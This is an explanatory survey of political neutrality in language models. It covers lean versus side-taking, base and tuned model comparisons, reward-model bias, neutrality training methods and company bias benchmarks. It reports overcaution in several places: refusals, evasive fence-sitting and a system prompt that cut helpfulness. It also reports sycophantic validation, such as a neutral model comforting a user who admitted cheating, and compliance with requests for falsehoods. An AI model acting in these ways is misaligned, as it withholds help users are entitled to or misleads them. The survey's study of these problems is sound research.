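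Writers usually keep descriptions of armed groups neutral by attributing contested labels to whoever applies them. The United States listed Hezbollah as a foreign terrorist organization in 1997, while the European Union listed only its military wing, in 2013. Calling Hezbollah "a terrorist group" or "a resistance movement" therefore adopts either one government's label or the group's own. Both supporters and opponents can accept as true the description "a Lebanese political party and armed group that the United States lists as a terrorist organization." It also fits OpenAI's rule about citing a source for loaded terms and Anthropic's preference for neutral ones.

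Some readers will take the refusal to say "terrorist" in the model's own voice as a concession to the group, and others will ask why the answer quotes Washington and not Beirut. Under the 2025 Spec's exception for human rights violations, a model should say that massacring civilians is wrong, and once it has said so about a particular attack, many readers will feel that it has judged the group. Even Stray and colleagues, who would rather include dangerous ideas than suppress them, make an exception for imminent incitement to violence.

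### Is neutrality possible at all?

These cases support a general argument that no answer can be fully neutral. An answer includes some facts and leaves out others, and facts can change people's minds. A model that never influenced anybody's politics would have to withhold the information most likely to change the user's view, which Stray and colleagues call pathological. Presenting each side requires deciding which positions are too marginal to include. Deciding that a question is contested is also open to challenge. For example, one of Anthropic's traits for Claude is to avoid strong partisan stances where "reasonable people can disagree", but people disagree about which questions qualify.

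A model can also refuse to answer. Stray and colleagues accept that refusal may be a valid form of neutrality, while OpenAI holds that it favours the status quo. OpenAI seems right about the Tiananmen question, where silence helps a government that censors the subject. It is less obviously right about Frump. If a model declines to describe any politician, it is hard to say which side gains, and the refusal mainly hurts the user who wanted to know something.

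A 2025 position paper by Fisher and colleagues argues that political neutrality in AI is impossible but can be approximated. Even if no answer is perfectly neutral, some answers are less partisan than others. In the survey, approval of the balanced answers was nearly equal, at 0.68 and 0.69, while approval of the liberal answers was 0.47 and 0.75. A developer can train a model towards the balanced answers.

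The reply works once someone has chosen what to approximate. Mapmakers face a similar choice, since a flat map of the world can preserve areas or shapes but not both, and improving one may make the other worse. Omitting Frump's conviction brings an answer closer to equal approval but further from a fair description. The impossibility argument is therefore a much stronger objection to a developer who simply calls a model neutral than to one who names a standard, publishes the instructions and reports how closely the model meets them.

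### When governments write the instructions

Governments have begun to set such standards too. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, as Stray and colleagues note. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers language models that federal agencies buy. It describes neutral models as nonpartisan tools that do not favour ideological dogmas, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma.

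In the survey, diversity, equity and inclusion at work was one of the 20 issues with two sides, and a neutral answer had to win over both. Raters following different instructions to be neutral could disagree about such an answer. A rater who followed the order's example could reasonably mark it down for giving supporters of these programmes their best case, while one who followed Anthropic's list would mark it down for leaving that case out.

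China does not present its rules for generative AI as neutral. Its interim measures, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold core socialist values and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. Under such rules, a provider would be safe giving the Tiananmen answer that OpenAI rejects as evasive and could get into trouble for the one OpenAI approves. If Boris Frump governed a country with similar laws, raters there might have to mark down answers that gave his critics' case, however polite and accurate. The model's mild answers about him would then look much like those of a model whose raters wanted balance. OpenAI commits to being open with users of its own products when local laws significantly change how its models behave. Without such disclosure, a user who reads "a well-known politician" cannot tell which instruction to raters produced it.

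## Taking no side compared with having no lean

Neutrality involves both how often a model takes a side and which side it takes when it does. Suppose a model calls Boris Frump "a well-known politician" nine times in ten and praises him the tenth time. It seldom takes a side, but it always takes his when it does, so his critics have good reason to call it slanted.

Let $P$ and $I$ be the shares of praise and insult in a model's answers. The model takes a side in a share $P + I$ of them, and its lean is

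$$\frac{P - I}{P + I},$$

which is 1 if every answer that takes a side is praise, −1 if every one is an insult, and 0 if they are equally common. Ceron and colleagues used the same formula to score the stance of training documents.

A neutrality instruction can lower the first quantity while the second grows, because it gives raters no guidance when neither answer is neutral. Suppose raters choose the neutral description over the praise 95% of the time. Between the praise and the insult, they follow their own taste and choose the praise 75% of the time. With starting probabilities of 45/45/10 and $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.45 for the insult, 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 for the praise and 3 × 19 × 0.10 = 5.7 for the neutral description. Dividing by their sum, 7.5, gives the last row of the table.

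| Model | Praise | Insult | Neutral | Takes a side | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 90% | 0 |
| Trained, raters indifferent between praise and insult | 16% | 16% | 68% | 32% | 0 |
| Trained, raters prefer praise to insult 75% of the time | 18% | 6% | 76% | 24% | 0.5 |

The last model gives the most neutral answers and is the only one that leans. If a million people ask it about Frump, about 180,000 get praise and 60,000 get an insult.

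Averaging the answers hides the difference. If praise counts as 1, an insult as −1 and a neutral description as 0, the last model averages 0.12. A model that never gives a neutral answer and praises Frump 56% of the time would have the same average.

### More neutral answers after tuning

*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldPOLL, a test of how models respond to real politicians. It contains 4,600 posts from X by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, with 100 posts from each country's ruling bloc and 100 from its opposition. The researchers translated the posts into English and removed uncontroversial ones.

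The study used seven prompts for each post. Five are multiple-choice questions about alignment, favorability, compatibility, agreement and support, with the answers support, oppose, neutral and not sure. For the other two, the model writes a reply to the post or a comment to share with it, and a second model classifies the text. Human checkers agreed with the second model on 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments.

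Osman and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions using only the multiple-choice prompts, so the second model's errors don't affect these results.

| Model | Neutral answers, base → tuned | Agreement, all answers | Agreement without neutral and not-sure answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% → 22.1% | 60.8% → 49.5% | 67.8% → 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 11.4% | 56.9% → 61.7% | 70.1% → 73.9% |
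| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% → 16.2% | 56.5% → 54.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% |

All three tuned models gave neutral answers more often than their base versions, though none did so even a quarter of the time.

The agreement columns measure whether a model gives the same answer to the same post when the prompt changes, not its political direction. A model that supported every post by one party and opposed every post by its rival would have perfect agreement, and so would a model that supported everybody. Gemma's agreement fell by 11 points after tuning, but it hardly changed with neutral and not-sure answers removed. The tuned Gemma was evidently switching between taking a side and taking none, and contradicted itself about as often as before.

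The matched comparison covers neutrality and consistency, so it doesn't show whether tuning changed the models' lean. Osman and colleagues do report which way nine tuned models leaned on posts from five countries, counting a stance only if the model kept it across prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna supported 4% of the posts from Russia's ruling bloc and opposed 17%. It supported 42% of the Russian opposition's posts and opposed 2%. By the formula above, the leans are −0.62 and 0.91, even though the model had no consistent stance on most of the posts. Most models also favoured American Democrats' posts over Republicans'.

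Not every lean of this kind is a fault. In the Russian posts, GPT-5.6 Luna opposed conspiracy theories and support for the war in Ukraine, among other positions, and a developer might well want a model to oppose these. Some leans are also not political. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never opposed any bloc in the five countries, and EuroLLM supported every bloc more often than it opposed it. Both seem to have a habit of agreeing, which would look like a political lean to anyone who tested them only on one party's posts.

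### Base and tuned models against survey respondents

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), the best-known early comparison of base and tuned models, measured direction. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability each model gave to each answer letter with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Their score depends on how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. It is 1 when the distributions match perfectly and 0 when they sit at opposite ends of the scale.

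| Model | Match with conservatives | Moderates | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (OpenAI, base) | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, tuned) | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
| j1-grande (AI21, base) | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, tuned) | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 |

The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes. The answers of OpenAI's later tuned models were closest to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people, while AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models. Comparing the base and tuned models may not isolate the effect of tuning, because the companies published little about how they trained them.

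The table also shows that text-davinci-003 matched liberals' views less closely than davinci did. Tuning had pushed the model towards the most common liberal answer. On most questions it gave more than 99% of its probability to a single answer, such as approving of Joe Biden, whereas real liberals disagree with one another.

Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out of this score, so it measures lean more than side-taking. They counted refusals separately and found that the tuned models rarely refused, in some cases only 1–2% of the time, although developers encourage such models not to take a stance on contentious issues.

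Later work mostly confirms that tuned models lean left on American questions, but its findings on base models differ from earlier ones. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) compared models' wording with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, classified their policy recommendations, scored their tone towards 290 public figures, and gave them three political orientation tests. Tuned models came out left of centre on all four measures. Base models scored near the centre on the orientation tests but leaned mildly left on the other three. On the tone measure, which is the closest to the Frump prompt, base models favoured left-of-centre figures much less strongly than tuned models did. This fits the results for OLMo 3, whose stances leaned the same way at every stage of training.

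A single left-right score can also hide strong leanings on particular topics. Santurkar and colleagues found that even generally liberal models matched conservatives on religion. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that apparently moderate models held strongly partisan positions on particular topics, which cancelled out in the average. The same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another.

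### When tuning reverses the direction

Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, found a way to get usable answers from base models. They gave each model one politician's answers to 60 yes-or-no questions from a Swiss voting advice questionnaire and had it predict that politician's answer to one more question. They repeated this for 192 members of the Swiss parliament. A model's bias score is its average probability of "yes" minus the share of the politicians who answered yes, in percentage points.

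| Statement about | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Tuned | Llama 3.1 70B, base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State security | 12.3 | 31.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| Free market | 6.9 | −6.9 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Redistribution | 9.5 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Stay-at-home parenting | 17.7 | −28.9 | 21.0 | −26.5 |
| Digitalization | −26.8 | −73.1 | −23.5 | 0.9 |
| Punishing criminals | −3.6 | −26.4 | −2.9 | −18.8 |
| Environment | 13.1 | 30.6 | 4.5 | 10.8 |

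Haller and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning has a small or moderate effect on most questions. This fits the 70B model, whose score moved by less than nine points on four of the seven questions. It fits the 8B model less well, since that model's average bias, ignoring direction, rose from 12.8 to 28.7 points.

The parenting statement was that it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time. Before tuning, both models overestimated how many politicians would agree, and afterwards both underestimated it by a larger margin. On digitalization, tuning almost eliminated the larger model's bias and made the smaller one's much worse. The 70B model's average bias was about the same before and after tuning, at 9.2 and 9.4, so the average alone doesn't show how its bias changed on individual topics.

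A score of zero here means a model matches Swiss members of parliament, who are not a neutral standard. The biases weren't consistently liberal or conservative across questions, except in GPT-3.5, which leaned liberal.

### How a lean gets past a neutrality instruction

A lean survives most easily when raters neither reward nor penalize it. If raters reward neutral answers and treat the two sides alike, a base model whose political continuations lean left 72% of the time and right 28% of the time will still lean left in 72% of the answers where it takes a side.

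Fine-tuning examples can add their own lean. OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples are more one-sided than its pretraining text, but the evidence linking them to the model's stances is only a correlation. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) tested models on US Supreme Court cases and found no significant correlation between the models' leanings and their post-training data.

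In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training data experimentally instead of relying on correlations. They trained the same base models on one of two collections of examples and had GPT-4o classify the models' answers to 550 questions on contested topics. WildChat consists of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant examples are neutral. Alpaca is synthetic, and 67% of its relevant examples support whatever is under discussion. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of a small Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points. Alpaca raised it by one point and raised support for immigration by 15. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them politics. The WildChat model probably became more neutral by imitating GPT-3.5, which already tended to answer neutrally.

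Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the model's stances less, because the better and worse answers in them usually differ in style rather than stance. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, which seems to understate it a little, since the neutral share on climate change fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the training method. When they trained on pairs of answers they had built to take opposite sides, DPO changed the model's stances a lot, while PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, barely changed them.

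Raters' views can influence a model whenever they choose between two slanted answers, as in the invented example above. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups OpenAI's tuned models matched best resemble the workers who rated outputs for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Those workers were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. The resemblance is suggestive, but OpenAI has not published who rated the models in the study, so nobody outside the company can check whether those raters also resembled the groups.

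A lean can also come from ratings that have nothing to do with politics. The blog essay *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* discusses early Anthropic models that had feedback training for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. After this training, the models endorsed both liberal and conservative statements more often, with a larger increase for liberal ones. They also moved towards Buddhism, which presumably no rater had asked for. The essay's theory is that raters rewarded nice and helpful answers, and the models learned to answer every question as a stereotypically nice and helpful person would. The models' habit of agreeing with whoever was asking may also explain part of the result.

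If something like this happens, an instruction about controversial topics will miss some of it, because raters apply it only to prompts they recognise as political. Any rater would recognise abortion and gun control as political, but a question about whether a parent should stay home with a toddler looks like a request for family advice. It is also one of the questions on which tuning reversed Llama's bias.

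### Leans in reward models

If a reward model prefers one side, RLHF will favour that side even where the raters had no preference.

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. Three openly available reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The difference was large on climate change, but on taxation the right-leaning statements scored higher.

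The researchers then tried to train reward models to score statements only on truth, using data such as everyday and scientific facts, after removing the few political examples they found. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the trained model still scored left-leaning statements higher. Superficial wording seemed to explain this for one of the four datasets but not for the others, and the researchers leave the cause open.

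A reward model's lean may come from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. They compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom". The pretrained models already differed in the same way. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, they needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap between Llama and Gemma, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both.

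A political lean could pass from base model to reward model in the same way as a preference for love or freedom. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to favor true statements, starting from Pythia, whose training text leans left. Nobody has shown that the lean in the text caused the lean in the rewards.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) turns the scores of seven reward models into probabilities and compares them with the Pew survey answers that Santurkar and colleagues used. The best-matched groups were largely the same across models, and they were Southerners with less formal education rather than the liberal graduates one might expect. Two of the seven, UltraRM and a model from OpenAssistant, appear to be models in which Fulay and colleagues had found a left lean.

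Both results could be right, because the studies measured different things. Fulay and colleagues looked at which of two statements a reward model scores higher. Elle looked at how closely the distribution of scores resembles a group's answers, and a reward model that scores the options almost equally will resemble whichever groups are most divided. The first measure seems more relevant for predicting what training does, since only differences in reward matter. If praise and insult start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.2 between them, equivalent to a 55% preference among raters, makes the praise 7.4 times as likely as the insult at $\beta = 0.1$. This ratio is the same however often the trained model gives the neutral description instead.

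### Two systems taking different tests

The main weakness of these comparisons is that base models often fail to answer questionnaires. Haller and colleagues found that, without worked examples, "yes" and "no" were usually not among the ten most likely next tokens for the base models they tested. With all 60 examples, OLMo's base model did answer, but always with "no". Santurkar and colleagues avoided the problem by looking only at the probabilities of the answer letters. This always produces a result, even if the model would nearly always have written something else.

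Muddled answers pull a score towards the centre. Suppose a base model picks at random between left and right answers 80% of the time and otherwise goes left 72% of the time. It would go left about 54% of the time overall (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 72%), which looks close to balanced. If tuning taught it to answer the question every time and changed nothing else, the figure would rise to 72%, and tuning would appear to have caused a lean that the base model already had. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) raises this possibility and treats its base-model results as inconclusive. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also warns against reading a score near the centre as centrism, since a model that ignores the content of the questions can score there too.

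A fairer test would use a task that both systems can do. Researchers could have each system complete "Boris Frump is a" a thousand times, under the same heading, and count the praise, insults and neutral descriptions. The test would still favour the base model, because people seldom ask a dialogue agent to finish a sentence, and its answer to an ordinary question about Frump might lean differently.

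## What training and prompting for neutrality achieve, and what they cost

A developer who wants mild answers about Boris Frump can train the model to give them or put an instruction in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's words. Training changes the model's parameters, so it affects every conversation until someone trains the model again. The instruction works only while it remains in the model's context, because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

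In the Frump example, if raters prefer the neutral description 95% of the time whatever text comes before the prompt, training at $\beta = 1$ multiplies that description's weight by 19 in every setting, on top of any effect of that text.

| Text before the prompt | Neutral share, base model | Neutral share, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Fan page | 7% | 59% |
| None | 10% | 68% |
| Encyclopedia heading | 74.5% | 98% |

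In this example, the heading alone has a slightly larger effect than the training alone, but anyone who can delete the heading can undo that effect. The training still works without the heading, and even on a fan page.

Anthropic uses both methods. Its character training affects Claude everywhere, while its system prompt, which it revises regularly, covers conversations on its own site, Claude.ai. Companies that build products on Claude through Anthropic's developer API don't have to follow its standards for political topics and can configure Claude to reflect their own views, within the usage policy. Their instructions can go against the training but can't remove it. Anyone with suitable hardware can also retrain an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen.

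A model that follows its system prompt more readily should be easier to make either neutral or partisan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model complies with system prompts asking for low-harm falsehoods more often than recent Claude models did.

### Training can weaken an instruction in the prompt

An instruction to be unbiased works only if training has taught the model to respond to it. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested what happens when all the training answers are slanted. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer thousands of opposed political requests from four editorial perspectives, two progressive and two conservative. From each perspective, the model gave strong answers to requests from that side and weak answers to requests from the other.

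They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these answers. They trained one version with a label in each prompt that described the editorial perspective behind the answer, another with the labels shuffled, and a third without labels. At test time they used a label absent from training, "UNBIASED", which described equal rigour towards all political perspectives. A Claude model graded the responses to Anthropic's collection of 1,350 paired requests.

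| Llama 3.1 8B | Even-handed pairs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned, told to be unbiased | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Slanted answers, no labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Slanted answers, shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Slanted answers, correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |

Fine-tuning on slanted answers lowered the model's even-handedness by about 32 points, and correct labels recovered a little under half of that loss. The labels presumably taught the model to connect each slant with a description, as *CTRL* connected styles with sources, so a new description could produce a different kind of answer. Harris and colleagues take the result to show the direction of the effect rather than its exact size, partly because related Claude models wrote the training answers and graded the outputs.

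The original model was still the most even-handed, so a developer with balanced training data would have no reason to use this method. It is meant for developers who know their feedback is slanted and can describe the slant but not remove it. For example, a company whose raters mostly admire Frump could label their judgments accordingly.

### What users and graders make of a neutrality prompt

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested how a neutrality prompt affects readers' judgments of models' answers. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

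According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans both thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. A simple instruction to be neutral made the models seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans, and users reported being more satisfied.

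This is good evidence that a simple instruction changes how people see the answers, but weaker evidence that the answers got better. The prompted answers were also more ambivalent, and readers have less to object to when an answer avoids commitment. Telling whether an answer is fairer or just vaguer requires measuring usefulness separately.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) matched 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights. They asked a model how good, bad, right or wrong each subject was, using five wordings. GPT-5.5 then gave the model two scores. Sentiment consistency measures whether the two answers in a pair use similar framing, hedging and scrutiny. Helpfulness consistency measures how fully each answer does what the user asked. Despite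 its name, it averages scores for individual answers rather than comparing the two in a pair, so a model that helped both sides equally little would score badly.

Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the public system prompt from Claude.ai. Adding the prompt raised sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two hardly changed. Many answers that had been fully helpful became only partly helpful. They conclude that prompting alone does not remove this kind of bias.

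Anthropic could reasonably reply that some of the lost helpfulness was never desirable. Even without the system prompt, Claude scored about 90% for helpfulness when asked to argue that something was good or bad, but only 39% when the request was "Tell me how bad" something is. A person who types "Tell me how bad Boris Frump is" may want a diatribe, or may just be asking a loaded question. Anthropic wants Claude to make a case on request and otherwise to err towards balance, so a balanced answer to a loaded question is the right one, even though it lowers Claude's score on the benchmark. This defence is less convincing for another wording, which added "Don't hold back!" and on which Claude scored 38%.

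Claude 3 Opus, an older model, is an extreme example of caution. Of the six Claude models from different dates that Phan and colleagues list, it had the highest sentiment consistency, at 48.6%, and by far the lowest helpfulness, at 24.4%.

### A model trained to take no stance

If raters reward neutrality on every prompt, the resulting model can stay neutral when it shouldn't. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied language models' tendency to side with whoever asks them for personal advice. For comparison, they trained one model to take no stance.

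The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained. For each training prompt they sampled ten answers, five with an added instruction to be neutral and neither endorse nor criticise. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, labelled each answer as explicitly endorsing the user's action, implicitly endorsing it, critical of it or neutral. The researchers then used DPO to make neutral answers more likely than the other three kinds. This method applies the neutrality instruction from the Frump example without exceptions and uses a model as the rater.

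They trained and tested it separately on two collections, one of ordinary requests for advice and one of statements about harmful actions.

| Judge's label | Advice, before | Advice, after | Harmful actions, before | Harmful actions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.9% | 45.4% | 32.6% | 96.1% |
| Explicit endorsement or criticism | 11.5% | 7.8% | 15.7% | 0.6% |
| Implicit endorsement (the remainder) | about 85% | about 47% | about 52% | about 3% |

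The training had its intended effect. On advice questions, the model gave neutral answers almost five times as often as people did, whose answers were neutral only 9.5% of the time. But close to half of the model's answers implicitly endorsed what the user was doing.

The results on harmful actions are more worrying, even though nearly all of the neutral model's responses there counted as neutral. Other judge models found that it accepted users' framing and validated their feelings much more often than a model trained with the researchers' own method. When one user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, the neutral model replied that the user's feelings were valid and that everyone goes through tough times, but said nothing about the cheating. Its training had penalised endorsing or criticising the action, but not comforting the user. Similarly, a rule against crude wording still allows polite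 praise of Frump.

Users may also take such a reply as approval. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work in which people saw neutral statements as affirming, and argue that the problem is worse when users expect an AI to tell them if they are wrong.

In their own method, the model simulates the people whom the user's action affects, and training favours answers that none of them would veto. This resembles the equal-approval standard of Stray and colleagues, with the girlfriend as one of the sides. The trained model took an explicit stance on harmful actions 85.5% of the time, and only about 3% of those stances endorsed the action. But when Reddit posts asked who was at fault in a conflict, it more often blamed people whom other readers had cleared.

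There is still a case for taking no stance on politics, because a system that talks to millions of people could shift many of them in one direction, and someone who asks whether Frump is a good politician isn't planning to hurt anyone. But if a user says they are going to slash the tyres of every car with a Frump sticker, a neutral answer is bad. A rule that rewards the neutral label everywhere treats the two prompts alike. OpenAI's written rules at least make exceptions, which raters need to be able to apply.

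### Rewarding balance only when the answer is useful

A model can easily look balanced by being evasive, so Phan and colleagues designed a reward that gives evasion no advantage. They applied their method, Political Consistency Training, to Qwen3-14B using about 1,000 prompts.

Half of the prompts asked how good or bad a political position or figure is. The reward for answering these depended only on helpfulness and ranged from −4 for the least helpful answers, such as refusals, to 2 for direct and thoughtful ones.

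The other half had the form "Tell me about" a topic. A judge model compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample and gave it a slant score $b$ from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced. The judge also gave a helpfulness score $h$ from 0 to 2. The reward for answer $y$ was

$$r(y) = r_{\text{bias}}(b) \times r_{\text{help}}(h),$$

where $r_{\text{bias}}$ is 4 for a balanced answer, 2 for a mild slant and 1 for a strong one, and $r_{\text{help}}$ is 0, 1 or 3. Multiplying them gives these rewards.

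| | Strong slant | Mild slant | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or useless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sits on the fence | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Helpful | 3 | 6 | 12 |

"A well-known politician" would probably count as fence-sitting and score 4, while a full account of what Frump's admirers and critics think would score 12. A helpful answer with a mild slant scores 6, so even that beats the bland answer. If the reward measured only balance, the bland answer and the full account would both score 4, and the model could give whichever was easier to produce.

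| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

Both of Qwen's scores rose sharply, whereas Claude's system prompt had raised one and lowered the other. The comparison makes the method look better than it is, since some of the test questions closely resemble the training prompts and the other companies had not trained their models for this test. But Qwen also improved on Anthropic's paired requests, which are worded quite differently. Its even-handedness there rose from 82% to 98%, and its refusals fell from 4% to zero. It also mentioned opposing views slightly more often, so it hadn't become more helpful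 by dropping its caveats.

Training Qwen to write even-handedly reduced its political lean but did not remove it when the model had to choose between policies. Phan and colleagues had it pick between pairs of US policy proposals and placed the results on a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Mitt Romney at 9.5. Training moved Qwen from −8.1 to −5.0. They had aimed the method at biased presentation rather than at policy preferences, so the remaining lean doesn't mean the method failed.

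The method also depends on where the judge places the middle. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the left-leaning and right-leaning samples, and if its right-leaning sample about Frump were too mild, the midpoint would shift to the left. In an audit of several models for this role, 98% of Gemini's pairs differed clearly enough to use, against 45% of GPT-5.5's. A clear difference between two samples doesn't show that their midpoint is fair.

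### Choosing the lean directly

In Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, the choice of a middle is a number that anyone can inspect. The researchers turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. An answer's reward is a weighted sum of its scores. Arguing for liberal positions and arguing for conservative ones are separate criteria, so the researchers could change the lean by adding an amount $\delta$ to one weight and subtracting it from the other:

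$$r_{\text{new}}(y) = r(y) + \delta\,[c(y) - l(y)],$$

where $c(y)$ and $l(y)$ are the answer's scores for conservative and liberal argument.

For each value of $\delta$, the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer to every training prompt from the same pool of candidates, then fine-tuned a model on those answers. As $\delta$ rose, all three models they tested gave more conservative answers, including on political topics left out of the fine-tuning. The changes covered a range about as wide as the differences among existing models. Scores on general knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable.

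Only the rating rule changed between runs, so the experiment is direct evidence that the rule can set a model's lean. The correlations between training data and stances in OLMo 3 could not establish that. The experiment also shows that a developer can correct a lean or create one by changing the same number.

In the formula, an answer that argues both sides equally and one that argues neither both have $c(y) - l(y) = 0$, so changing $\delta$ doesn't affect the reward for either. Other weights, such as the one for helpfulness, determine whether the model explains the dispute about Frump or avoids it. Changing those weights can also shift the lean unintentionally. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the reward for helpfulness, some models became more liberal, especially Gemma when the conservative weight was high.

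### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranges from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. For example, the neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one includes the claim that the country is being invaded.

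GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several deserve coverage
- refusing without a valid reason

The models showed little bias on neutral or slightly slanted questions and a moderate amount on charged ones. Charged liberal wording pulled them further from objectivity than charged conservative wording did. Refusals and dismissals were rare, and bias usually took the form of one of the other three faults. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. OpenAI's own examples of objective answers also scored above zero.

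OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure depends heavily on how often people ask about politics. If one response in a thousand were political, up to a tenth of the political responses could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

Anthropic's 1,350 paired requests cover 150 topics. The table combines Anthropic's results from November 2025 with those of Phan and colleagues, who ran the same test on newer models in 2026. "Opposing views" is the share of answers that acknowledge the other side.

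| Model | Tested by | Even-handedness | Opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anthropic | 97% | at most 31% | at most 9% |
| Grok 4 | Anthropic | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | Anthropic | 89% | at most 31% | at most 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Anthropic | 66% | 31% | 9% |
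| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Phan and colleagues | 91% | 37% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Phan and colleagues | 90% | 42% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Phan and colleagues | 90% | 37% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Phan and colleagues | 82% | 27% | 7% |
| Grok 4.3 | Phan and colleagues | 53% | 30% | 10% |

These results don't establish a trend over time. Anthropic tested Grok 4, Llama 4 and its own models with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it warns that such differences can affect the scores. The two groups also used different graders. In a later update on election safeguards, Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 a score of 95%, five points above the figure from Phan and colleagues. The system prompt or the grader may account for the gap.

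Graders can disagree, particularly about evasion. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed. The Claude graders failed such pairs because the answer hadn't engaged with the request. A company could therefore raise its score by using a more lenient grader.

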